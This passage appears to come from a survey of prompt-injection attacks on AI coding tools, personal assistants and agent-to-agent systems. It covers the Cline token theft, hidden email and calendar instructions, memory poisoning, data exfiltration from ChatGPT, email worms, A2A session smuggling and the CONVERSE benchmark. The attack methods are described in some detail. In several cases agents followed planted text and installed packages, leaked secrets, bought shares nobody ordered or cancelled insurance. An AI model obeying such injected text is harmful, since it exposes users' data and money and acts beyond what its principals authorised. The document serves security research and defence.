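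### The Cline compromise

Cline is a coding tool with around five million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt and let Claude run any command.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the problem later that month and described it in *Clinejection*. He tested it on a copy of the project, using an issue title disguised as a tool error, with a request that Claude install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test. This model was older than the one that refused hackerbot-claw, but the type of request probably mattered too. Coding tools routinely install packages, whereas vandalising a front page is an odd thing for a reviewer to do.

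The sorting workflow could not publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with another workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant files there for the nightly job to pick up. The credentials used to publish the nightly version also worked for the regular version. An attacker could therefore have used a single issue title to get malware onto the machines of Cline's users.

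Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, tried several other contacts over the following weeks and got no useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow the same day. Cline then told him it had replaced all its publishing credentials, but it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

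The new version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), confirms that the attacker used a compromised token. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, counted about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. OpenClaw is not malware and the rest of Cline's program was unchanged, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. Still, users had not asked for OpenClaw, and the attacker could as easily have installed something worse.

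The token was certainly stolen, but it is not certain how. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a tool he had published for this kind of attack. He thinks the issue-sorting workflow was the most obvious way in, but he could not show that the thief had used it. Cline admitted that its slow response was unacceptable and that Khan had been right to doubt its replacement of the credentials.

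### Flaws in the vendors' own tools

Cline had configured its workflow badly, so a vendor could reasonably blame Cline. The attacks in Guan's "Comment and Control", published in April 2026, were harder to blame on users. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan tested three products that the vendors themselves supplied for use on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Text in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment made each product find and disclose credentials. The stolen data also left through GitHub, as a comment, a log entry or a commit, so the attacker needed no server.

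Two of the tools could start as soon as the hostile text arrived. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the instructions were invisible in the view that person would normally see. GitHub had also added three barriers around Copilot, which filtered secrets, scanned outgoing code for them and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three, partly because Copilot has to be able to send its work to GitHub.

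SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, blocked one command and paid $100, though it told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to the model's instructions and paid $1,337. GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it after Guan supplied more evidence. It paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation.

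Guan thinks none of this removes the cause, because the tools still have more power than their tasks require. Blocking one command leaves others that reveal the same secrets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies issued a public advisory, so users of older versions were not warned of the risk. The published accounts describe demonstrations and mention no victims.

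Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code action had a flaw in its check on who could start it. By default, people needed permission to change the project, but the check let through any account that GitHub labelled as a bot, on the assumption that the project's administrators had installed and trusted it. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, showed that this assumption was wrong, because anyone can register a bot on GitHub and it can open issues on public projects that have never installed it.

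From there, an injection could obtain credentials that let the attacker rewrite the project. Anthropic's own repository for the action used an affected workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached the projects that depended on it. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account by default, and RyotaK published the details in June.

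RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it, and many projects had copied the example. Anthropic's documentation described this setting as risky but acceptable for workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that could only label issues. RyotaK showed that even permission to edit issues could be enough for an attack. An attacker could trick the sorting tool into revealing its access token, then use the token to rewrite an issue that a trusted developer had just opened for Claude. A second, more powerful workflow would then accept the issue because the developer had opened it, and would read the attacker's text.

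Anthropic changed the action to ignore text edited after the workflow starts. It also closed several routes that could leak secrets, and paid RyotaK $4,800 in all. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, calls the company very responsive but still advises against letting strangers trigger the action. No source reports that anyone exploited the bot flaw, but attackers did exploit variants of the bad configuration before RyotaK published, and he lists Cline as an example.

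### Fake error reports

A developer who keeps Claude Code away from public issues can still expose it to hostile text by asking it for help with a bug. In June 2026 Tenet Security demonstrated this attack, which it called "agentjacking", using Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from running software.

Websites that use Sentry publish an identifier so that visitors' browsers can send it error reports. Anyone who has the identifier can send false reports. Tenet wrote reports that contained what looked like Sentry's advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asked a coding tool to deal with outstanding errors, the tool fetched the report over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. It then followed the advice and ran a package that Tenet controlled.

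Each step used a permission that somebody had deliberately granted, much as Hardy's compiler did. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that security software had nothing abnormal to detect, and that coding tools ran the package even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable identifiers, but many of them may have developers who never connect a coding tool to Sentry. The stronger result is that the test package ran. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports more than 100 agents in controlled testing, with confirmed cases at organisations from large companies to independent developers, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports more than 100 organisations. Muncaster gives a success rate of 85 per cent across the most popular coding tools, but not the number of attempts.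 Tenet sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but even a much lower rate would matter because a false report costs almost nothing to send.

The package was built for validation, and the reports mention no theft. Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Tenet says Sentry responded by filtering the text used in the demonstration, which an attacker could reword. Sentry cannot easily refuse error reports from strangers, because many of the errors happen in strangers' browsers.

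### Attacks relayed between a victim's own agents

In RyotaK's chained attack, the attacker had to carry a stolen credential from one coding tool to the next. Some systems make this step unnecessary because they divide a task among several agents that pass text to one another. One agent might read web pages, another might run code, and an orchestrator decides which acts next. The agent that reads the attacker's text may have no dangerous permissions, but it reports to the orchestrator, which can call on agents that do.

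In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov put hostile content in web pages and files, then gave ordinary multi-agent frameworks tasks that involved reading it. The reading agent passed the content on in its report. The orchestrator treated the attacker's text as information about how to complete the task, and had the code-running agent execute a malicious program. With GPT-4o, attacks from web pages succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Against some combinations of model and orchestrator, attacks succeeded in every trial.

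These rates come from older models and are a poor guide to current ones. The attacks could work even when each agent, tested alone, resisted injection or refused harmful actions, and this finding has held up better because it concerns the system's structure. An agent that reads a page and accurately reports what it found is working as intended. The agent that runs code then receives the text from another agent in the system, with nothing to mark which part an outsider wrote.

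In Datadog's advice for workflows, Hamsen and colleagues recommend treating a model's output with as much suspicion as the text from strangers that it has read. In their example, a model sorts pull requests by writing one of three category names to a file, and an ordinary program rejects anything else. An injection could still put a pull request in the wrong category, but it could not pass an instruction to the next step.

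## Attacks on personal assistants through email, calendars and memory

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send text that the person's AI assistant will read, much as strangers can reach a coding tool by contributing to an open-source project. The assistant may have access to years of correspondence, a calendar, a phone camera and home heating, and most of its users are not engineers.

### How an unopened message gets in

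A mailbox is usually too large for a model's context, so an email assistant searches it first. Software compares the user's request with every stored message and adds the closest matches to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out that this search can pull in any document in the mailbox unless developers restrict it. That includes an email whose sender wrote it to be found, even if the recipient ignored it.

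Calendars can be even more open, because Google Calendar can add a stranger's invitation before the recipient has responded. Users can limit this to known senders, but Google warns that doing so may show senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) suspect in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that most people never change the default. The stricter setting also would not stop invitations from someone the user knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

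Usually the user has to ask about their emails or meetings before the assistant reads the attacker's text. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack, since people ask such questions several times a day. An assistant that summarises notifications as they arrive reads the text without being asked.

How long an attack lasts depends on where the malicious text ends up. Text in a single conversation is gone when the conversation ends. A calendar event remains, and according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), it can trigger the attack again when the user asks about their events, though not every time. Stored memory can last even longer. Many assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations, and Microsoft warns that an assistant will treat a planted memory as the user's own preference. A single exposure can then affect conversations on unrelated subjects long after the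 user has forgotten the page or email it came from.

### The Gemini invitations

In early 2025 Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email, then asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings they had that week. They also considered shared documents as a way to deliver the instructions.

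Gemini had a safeguard against this. Its orchestrator calls on separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions, and those agents cannot call one another or see one another's context. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the orchestrator, and the attacker wrote one of those titles. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov found the same weakness in other multi-agent systems. The attacker planted an instruction to act when the user next replied, so a user who thanked Gemini for reading out the week's meetings could switch on the boiler.

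The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes:

| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes what Gemini tells the user in one conversation | Phishing (very high), abusive messages (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Adds a false item to Gemini's saved information | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
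| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching on lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on an Android phone | Streaming video of the user (critical), stealing emails (critical), a worm (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk scores from a standard for car security. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often an opportunity comes up, and how much the victim has to do. A computing graduate could carry out nearly all the attacks with a laptop, the victim's email address and less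 than a day to prepare. Their likelihood score is 2.5, which counts as "very likely". Phishing scored lower because the victim also has to type in their details.

The study uses "likelihood" to mean how easy an attack is to attempt, and it gives no success rates. It reports that 73 per cent of threats were rated high or worse, but its list shows 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. The researchers did not run every scenario themselves. The memory scenario relies on someone else's earlier blog post, the phishing scenario extends the spam test, and they only describe the worm.

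The rating for memory poisoning seems too low. The scoring counts disinformation as a mild psychological harm with negligible financial effect, but in the study's own example, a planted memory makes Gemini keep recommending an investment, which could lose the user money.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and delayed publication while it worked on defences. Google says that it now asks for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, handles suspicious links more strictly and uses classifiers to detect injected instructions. It also says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences held. In its response, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical". The study reports no real victims, but the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's live products.

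Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed defences, which only partly match Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or below. This estimate is fragile because the average likelihood score behind it is 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which the likelihood moves up a band. The score is based on the assumption that, with these defences in place, an attacker would need an AI specialist, a cluster of graphics processors and months of work. One more point on any factor would return the worst threats to "high". An AI agent that can write and revise attacks by itself could plausibly add that point, since it reduces the expertise and time that a human attacker needs.

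The security expert Bruce Schneier is less hopeful about defences of this kind. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), he praises the research but shares David C's doubts about a complete solution.

### Planted recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were planting favourable memories about themselves in people's AI assistants, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts for planting such memories, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

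The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message combined the request the visitor expected, for a summary of the page, with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store in memory. Free software produces such buttons, and its makers promote the technique as search optimisation for language models.

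This differs from the Gemini attacks because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. A defence that gives the user's words more authority than a web page's would therefore give the company's instruction the same authority as the user's words.

According to Microsoft, none of the companies were criminals, and one sold security products. A person who clicks for a summary has not agreed to biased advice later, though some of the companies may have seen little difference between this practice and ordinary search optimisation. Several of the prompts concerned health or money. Microsoft also worries about websites with comment sections, because an assistant that treats the site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

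This is the only attack on personal assistants described here that researchers have found in widespread use. It is also the clearest case of influencing a person through the assistant's later advice. The assistant sends no data and makes no forbidden tool call, and the person makes the final decision, so nothing afterwards looks like a security breach.

However, Microsoft counted only attempts. It did not report how many people clicked, how many memories were saved or whether anybody received different advice as a result. Its most striking example, a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a planted recommendation, is invented. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked when it tested them, which is a partial fix for one product. Users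 of most assistants can look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but few will check unless they have reason to be suspicious.

*When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by D'Oleire Uquillas, describes a laboratory study of planted memories by Atharv Singh Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University. They studied ElizaOS, open-source software for agents that handle cryptocurrency and chat with people on several platforms. An attacker gave an agent a false rule about where to send money, and the agent saved it to memory. When a different user later asked for a legitimate transfer, the agent sent the funds to the attacker.

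The researchers then tested four models on more than 150 tasks with over 500 attacks. Even the strongest models followed planted memories more than half the time. Labelling outside text as data worked well against ordinary injections but did nothing against false memories, which the agent already accepted as its own. Asking the user to confirm a payment also helped little, because the agent put the attacker's address in the confirmation request. Extra security training cut the attacks' success rate to about 2 per cent on the simpler tasks.

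The models included GPT-4o mini, so the exact rates are out of date. ElizaOS was also an unusually easy target because one user's false memory could affect another user. A personal assistant normally keeps a separate memory for each person, so an attacker would have to poison each one separately.

### Getting data out of ChatGPT

To steal data from a mailbox through an AI assistant, an attacker has to get an instruction to the assistant and then extract the data. OpenAI has repeatedly had to block ways of extracting data from ChatGPT.

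In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a user who had connected Gmail and asked the agent to research that day's emails. One email contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed. It took an employee's name and address from a genuine HR email and sent them to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

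The data left from OpenAI's computers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the leak, and nothing on the user's screen showed it. Radware calls the attack "zero-click". The user never had to open the email or follow a link, but did have to ask for the research.

Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. The researchers rewrote the email over several rounds, using the agent's visible reasoning to see why each version had failed. The final version worked every time in repeated tests, though they do not say how many they ran.

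Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. Radware says OpenAI quietly fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the researchers had no evidence that attackers had used it. Radware later demonstrated ZombieAgent, another attack through connected email. According to eWeek, it can persist inside a user's account.

Check Point, another security company, found two more ways for data to leak out in 2026. Its *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden connection to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI closed it on 20 February, and The Hacker News reports no evidence of malicious use.

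Check Point's second finding, published on 8 September, was a way to pass data between ChatGPT accounts without an internet connection. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate container, a sealed-off space that should have no contact with anyone else's. But the containers fetched software from the same internal store and could attach notes to items there, so one account's container could read a note left by another's. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the store as a "shared clipboard".

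In the demonstration, the victim sent ChatGPT an ordinary message and received a normal answer. Meanwhile, ChatGPT collected a command from the attacker's note, read the victim's connected Gmail account and left the results where the attacker's account could pick them up. The only sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label. Divya (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that the label appeared afterwards, too late for the victim to refuse.

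In this attack, the attacker stole email but did not use it to get in. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the first instruction: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation, or use a custom version of ChatGPT that someone had tampered with. Each requires more from the victim than ShadowLeak did. This attack was also a proof of concept, and OpenAI has shut down the internal store that made it possible.

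Closing an exit protects users from anyone who needs that exit, but it does not stop the assistant from following a stranger's instruction.

### Messages that spread from one assistant to another

An assistant that reads and writes email can pass an attack on to other assistants. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a test of this called Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Their hostile message contained a harmful instruction and a request to copy the whole message into whatever the assistant wrote next. The receiving assistant stored the message, retrieved it later while drafting an unrelated email, and included a copy along with private details from its user's mailbox. The next recipient's assistant could then do the same.

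*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one set-up, about one in five of the emails that an infected assistant wrote compromised another assistant. When the researchers passed the malicious message along a chain of 20 steps, it kept copying itself and stealing data almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rate fell to 64 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

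The assistants tested were simplified and ran old models in a controlled setting, and the work does not describe a worm spreading through public email. There is no single product to fix, because the attack depends on assistants that store incoming mail automatically and send what they write without a person reading it. A user who checks each draft has a chance to stop the worm from spreading further.

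*AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II as a test on toy systems and applies the idea to OpenClaw, the agent that somebody installed on Cline users' machines. Morris II, which spread by email, stopped working once the assistant no longer retrieved the hostile message, whereas AgentWorm was designed to persist in an infected agent and spread from there through several others. Like Morris II, it is an attack by researchers rather than an outbreak, but it targets software that people use.

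In all of this research, people wrote the first message. Kumar's *PromptSpy* instead simulates a sender made up of AI agents. Kumar works for the security company Forcepoint, which built the simulator. One agent invents a sender, another profiles the recipient, a third chooses a reason to write, and a fourth writes the email. In the example, an engineer interested in cloud security receives a polite invitation to a conference. The engineer sees only the visible text, but the engineer's assistant also processes anything hidden in the message, which may change the reply it drafts.

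PromptSpy demonstrates something close to the attack that would worry a defender most, because one machine chooses the approach and another reads the result. But it is a concept demonstration with no success rates, and its simulator does not carry out arbitrary instructions. It therefore cannot show whether a message agents tailor to one person gets past that person's assistant more often than a generic one.

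## Attacks in conversation between agents that serve different people

An attacking agent that sends an email gets one chance to steer the assistant that reads it, but in a conversation it can see how the assistant responds and adapt its next message. Companies now build channels for agents that serve different people to talk to each other, so that a traveller's assistant can deal directly with an airline's agent. The assistant has to take the airline's messages into account, even though the airline has its own interests.

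### How two agents work together

One standard for these conversations is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents with different owners find each other and exchange tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight. Under the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

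1. The assistant finds the airline's agent. It can fetch a file called an agent card from a fixed address on the airline's website, look in a catalogue of agents, or use an address that its developer entered beforehand.
2. The assistant reads the card, which gives the agent's name, a description of its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the kind of credentials it accepts. The assistant obtains those credentials by some route outside A2A.
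3. The assistant sends its request. The airline's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has its own identifier and a record of its current state.
4. If the airline's agent needs to know more, it marks the task "input required" and asks, say, where the traveller is flying from. The assistant replies under the same identifier, and the two can go back and forth for many turns. The agent can also pause to ask for an authorisation, which the assistant may pass up to its principal.
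5. The agent returns the result and marks the task completed. It can also mark a task failed, cancelled or rejected. After any of these, the task accepts no more messages.

Neither agent sees the other's model, tools, memory or plans. When the airline's agent asks a question, the assistant has to guess why.

MCP, which carried the fake error reports in Tenet's demonstration, connects an assistant to tools and data. A tool usually takes a structured request and returns one answer, whereas an agent can plan, ask questions and remember earlier exchanges. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the difference with a garage run by agents. A customer's assistant uses A2A to report a rattling noise, and the garage's agent asks for a video. A mechanic agent then uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and look up the repair, and uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a part.

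Hostile text can arrive through either protocol. Tenet's false error report had to work as written, but an agent at the other end of an A2A session can follow a failed message with a different one.

### What the protocol guarantees about the other side

A2A helps an assistant establish whom it is talking to, but not whether their messages are trustworthy. In production, agents must encrypt their connections and check the sender's credentials on every request they receive. The assistant should also check the certificate of the server it contacts. Red Hat (2025) notes that A2A handles identity in the web connection, not inside the messages. An honest hotel's agent could therefore pass on text written by a malicious guest over a connection that has passed every check.

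An agent's owner can sign its card, though A2A does not require this. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide that the developer must still decide whether to delegate work to whoever holds the key. Unsigned cards are riskier, because an impostor can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. Any card can also carry an injection in its description, which the assistant's model will read.

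A2A has no formal vocabulary for skills, so a model often has to choose between agents by how they describe themselves. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests for plane tickets and a set of agent cards that included one from a malicious agent. When one card had a positive description and another a negative one, the models chose the positive one about 98 per cent of the time. They still chose the more positive card 84 per cent of the time when the two descriptions were more similar, which is closer to a real market because few sellers describe themselves negatively. In another trial, a card that repeated the same description three times won about 90 per cent of the choices. An attacker could use this tactic without making a false claim, though the study was small and the models are old.

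The specification tells developers to validate input and clean user-provided content to prevent injection attacks. Software can do this for malformed data but not reliably for ordinary prose, for the reasons David C gives. *a2a samples*, a collection of example code, warns developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, but they have to supply the safeguards themselves.

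### Agent session smuggling

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious agent can do inside a legitimate A2A session. The team built a financial assistant that served the user and could buy shares, and a research assistant that worked for the attacker. When the financial assistant asked for market news, the research assistant sent extra messages before delivering it. The team calls this technique "agent session smuggling".

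In the first demonstration, the user looked up their portfolio and profile and then asked for a briefing on the AI market. When the financial assistant asked the research assistant for news, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. As the financial assistant answered them, it gradually gave away its instructions, its list of tools and its whole conversation with the user. Its log contains 17 entries from this exchange, all between the original request and the final answer.

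In the second attack, the research assistant presented its extra messages as further requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. This took only four log entries. The attacker had to know that the financial assistant had a tool for buying shares, but could have learned this from public information or from the first attack.

The user received the expected news and would probably have noticed nothing. The researchers could see the extra messages because they used a developer's interface, but an ordinary product would usually show only the final answer.

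Unit 42 built both agents, reports no success rate and has not seen the attack in real use. Its parent company also sells protection for AI systems. The share purchase was possible only because the assistant was designed to trade without asking the user, and a broker can avoid that design. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work against a commercial product.

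The researchers say their tests reveal no vulnerability in A2A itself, and they are right in that narrow sense. The research assistant used the ordinary facility for asking questions, which an airline's agent would need to ask where somebody is flying from. Each A2A message also carries a role that shows which side sent it. The financial assistant made the mistake of treating a supplier of news as someone entitled to read its history and place orders. But A2A makes this mistake easy, because a remote agent can send free text in the middle of a task. A protocol that allowed only filled-in forms would be safer, but agents could do much less with it.

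Unit 42 also argues that MCP does not allow this kind of attack, because MCP servers generally keep no memory of a session and do not run on AI models. But this is only how MCP servers are usually built, and the A2A Project itself suggests that an agent could offer some of its skills through MCP.

The researchers' proposed defences include context grounding, in which software compares each incoming message with the user's original request and ends the session if the subject drifts. This should catch a share purchase during a news briefing, but it would be much weaker against an agent that stays on the subject.

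### Manipulation without a hidden command

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) presents a benchmark built from requests that come with a plausible reason and contain no hidden command. For example, a travel agent's request for a customer's medical insurance number seems relevant if the customer wants to go diving.

The benchmark covers travel, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each domain. Each user has a task, personal data such as emails and medical records, and an assistant with tools for jobs such as sending email or cancelling insurance. The assistant deals with a service provider's agent, which can offer 158 to 184 options, depending on the domain. This agent attempts the attack while working on the user's task, and drops the attack after a few turns if the assistant resists. The researchers fixed the attack's goal and excuse in advance but left the conversation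 to the model. This resembles a real attacking agent more closely than the fixed texts used in most earlier tests do.

In 611 of the 864 attacks, the attacker seeks private information. In about a third of these, the attacker asks for something irrelevant, such as the user's employer during holiday planning. In slightly fewer, the attacker asks for related but unnecessary details, such as the dates of past trips. In the rest, the attacker asks for something the provider needs, but in too much detail. For example, a house hunter might reasonably mention that she needs a guest room without adding that her parents visit every month from Vancouver.

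The other 253 are security attacks, which try to change what the assistant does. Upselling accounts for 61 per cent of them. Another 24 per cent try to cancel something the user already has, such as an appointment or an insurance policy, and 15 per cent misuse the user's email.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. Gomaa and colleagues report results across all three domains for four of the seven models.

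| Model | Privacy, travel | Security, travel | Privacy, all domains | Security, all domains | Travel plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 85% | 60% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | – | – | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | – | – | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 73% | 11% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 60% | 37% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | – | – | 65% |
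| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 38% | 24% | 83% |

The last column comes from the privacy tests. The paper's headline ranges, 37 to 88 per cent for privacy and 2 to 60 per cent for security, mix the travel results with the averages for all domains. Two models leaked less than 37 per cent of the time in the travel tests.

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more personal data, because the models that tailor a plan well also comply with more requests for such data. The privacy results broadly fit this conclusion. Claude Haiku 3.5 looks safe partly because it left a third of the plan unfinished, which may have given the attacker fewer opportunities. The security results do not fit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 completed almost the same share of the plan, yet more than half of the security attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and very few succeeded against Sonnet 4.

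The type of request also mattered. Sonnet 4 revealed more than 90 per cent of the details that it should have shared only in a vaguer form. In insurance and real estate, it also revealed 58 to 72 per cent of the completely irrelevant details. With GPT-5, attacks through the user's email succeeded in 68 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the domain, and upselling succeeded in 48 to 66 per cent.

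The researchers read seven of the successful attacks closely. The provider's agent was helpful at first, and usually asked for private data in the second or third turn, after it had suggested a destination or priced a package. It often justified the request by citing a rule, such as a diving centre's supposed need for the name of the customer's doctor. The assistants never asked where the rule came from. When one agent asked about a customer's outdoor equipment for a safety assessment, the assistant supplied dates, prices and shops, when it could have just said that she had her own.

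In an insurance case, the user asked whether their sports cover was adequate and how to improve it. The provider's agent argued that a new policy made the existing cover redundant. The user's assistant cancelled the existing cover, along with some extended medical cover, without checking that the new policy included climbing and diving.

An instruction to consider whether each disclosure or action was necessary is easy to add, but it only partly prevented leaks in travel planning. The leak rate fell from 67 to 44 per cent of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 28 to 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

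All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The tests also put the assistants at a disadvantage, because they had instructions to cooperate, no outside source to check and no user to consult. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and a human check of 120 judgements found two errors. The upselling figures deserve more caution than the rest, because the judge counted an attack as successful if the final plan contained the expensive item, which an assistant might sometimes have chosen without any pressure.

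### Sellers that compete for the same buyer

Each assistant in those tests dealt with only one provider. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents could compare many competing businesses, for example to order a meal or hire a contractor. They then had some businesses manipulate the customers' agents, using tactics that included false credentials, false claims of popularity, frightening claims about rivals, and prompt injection.

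A Claude Sonnet model resisted all of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash generally resisted all but the strongest prompt injections. Prompt injections led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, to send all their payments to the manipulative seller. False credentials and claims of popularity also worked on the two small models without any injection.

A seller could also exploit the buyers without any deception, because they strongly favoured the first offer they received. A seller could therefore gain more from a quick reply than from a good product. Competition protects a buyer only if the buyer's assistant waits for the rival offers and compares them properly. As in the ConVerse tests, the market was artificial and the models are now old.

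### Whether the weakness is permanent

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that some of this weakness will remain however good the models become. Its simplest example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The request is fraudulent if the approval isn't real, but an assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore the genuine ones.

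The argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. These norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient can properly tell a doctor things that the doctor could not properly tell the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ask the same five questions about an assistant's actions. An attacker can lie about any of the answers, for instance by forging a sender or inventing a company policy. An attacker can also argue, without lying about them, that the action serves the user's interests.

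They then prove a short theorem. Take two situations that look identical to the assistant after it has checked everything it can. In the first, the action is appropriate. In the second, an attacker has faked the circumstances and the action is harmful. Since the assistant has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. Then:

- the chance that it carries out the attack is *p*;
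- the chance that it wrongly refuses the legitimate request is 1 − *p*.

The two chances add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. An assistant that follows a fixed rule is certain to make one of the two errors.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem does not show that one exists in every deployment. If the assistant can ask the head of department through a channel it trusts, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That forecast is reasonable, but the theorem neither supports nor contradicts it.

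The theorem also treats the two errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. An assistant that never pays out on an unconfirmed approval will not fall for a false one, but some of its principal's refunds will be late. Most people would accept that trade for large payments. Human accounts clerks face the same problem with forged letters, so companies require a second check above a certain sum. The argument does rule out an assistant that never consults anyone, never falls for a lie and never turns down a genuine request that it cannot verify.

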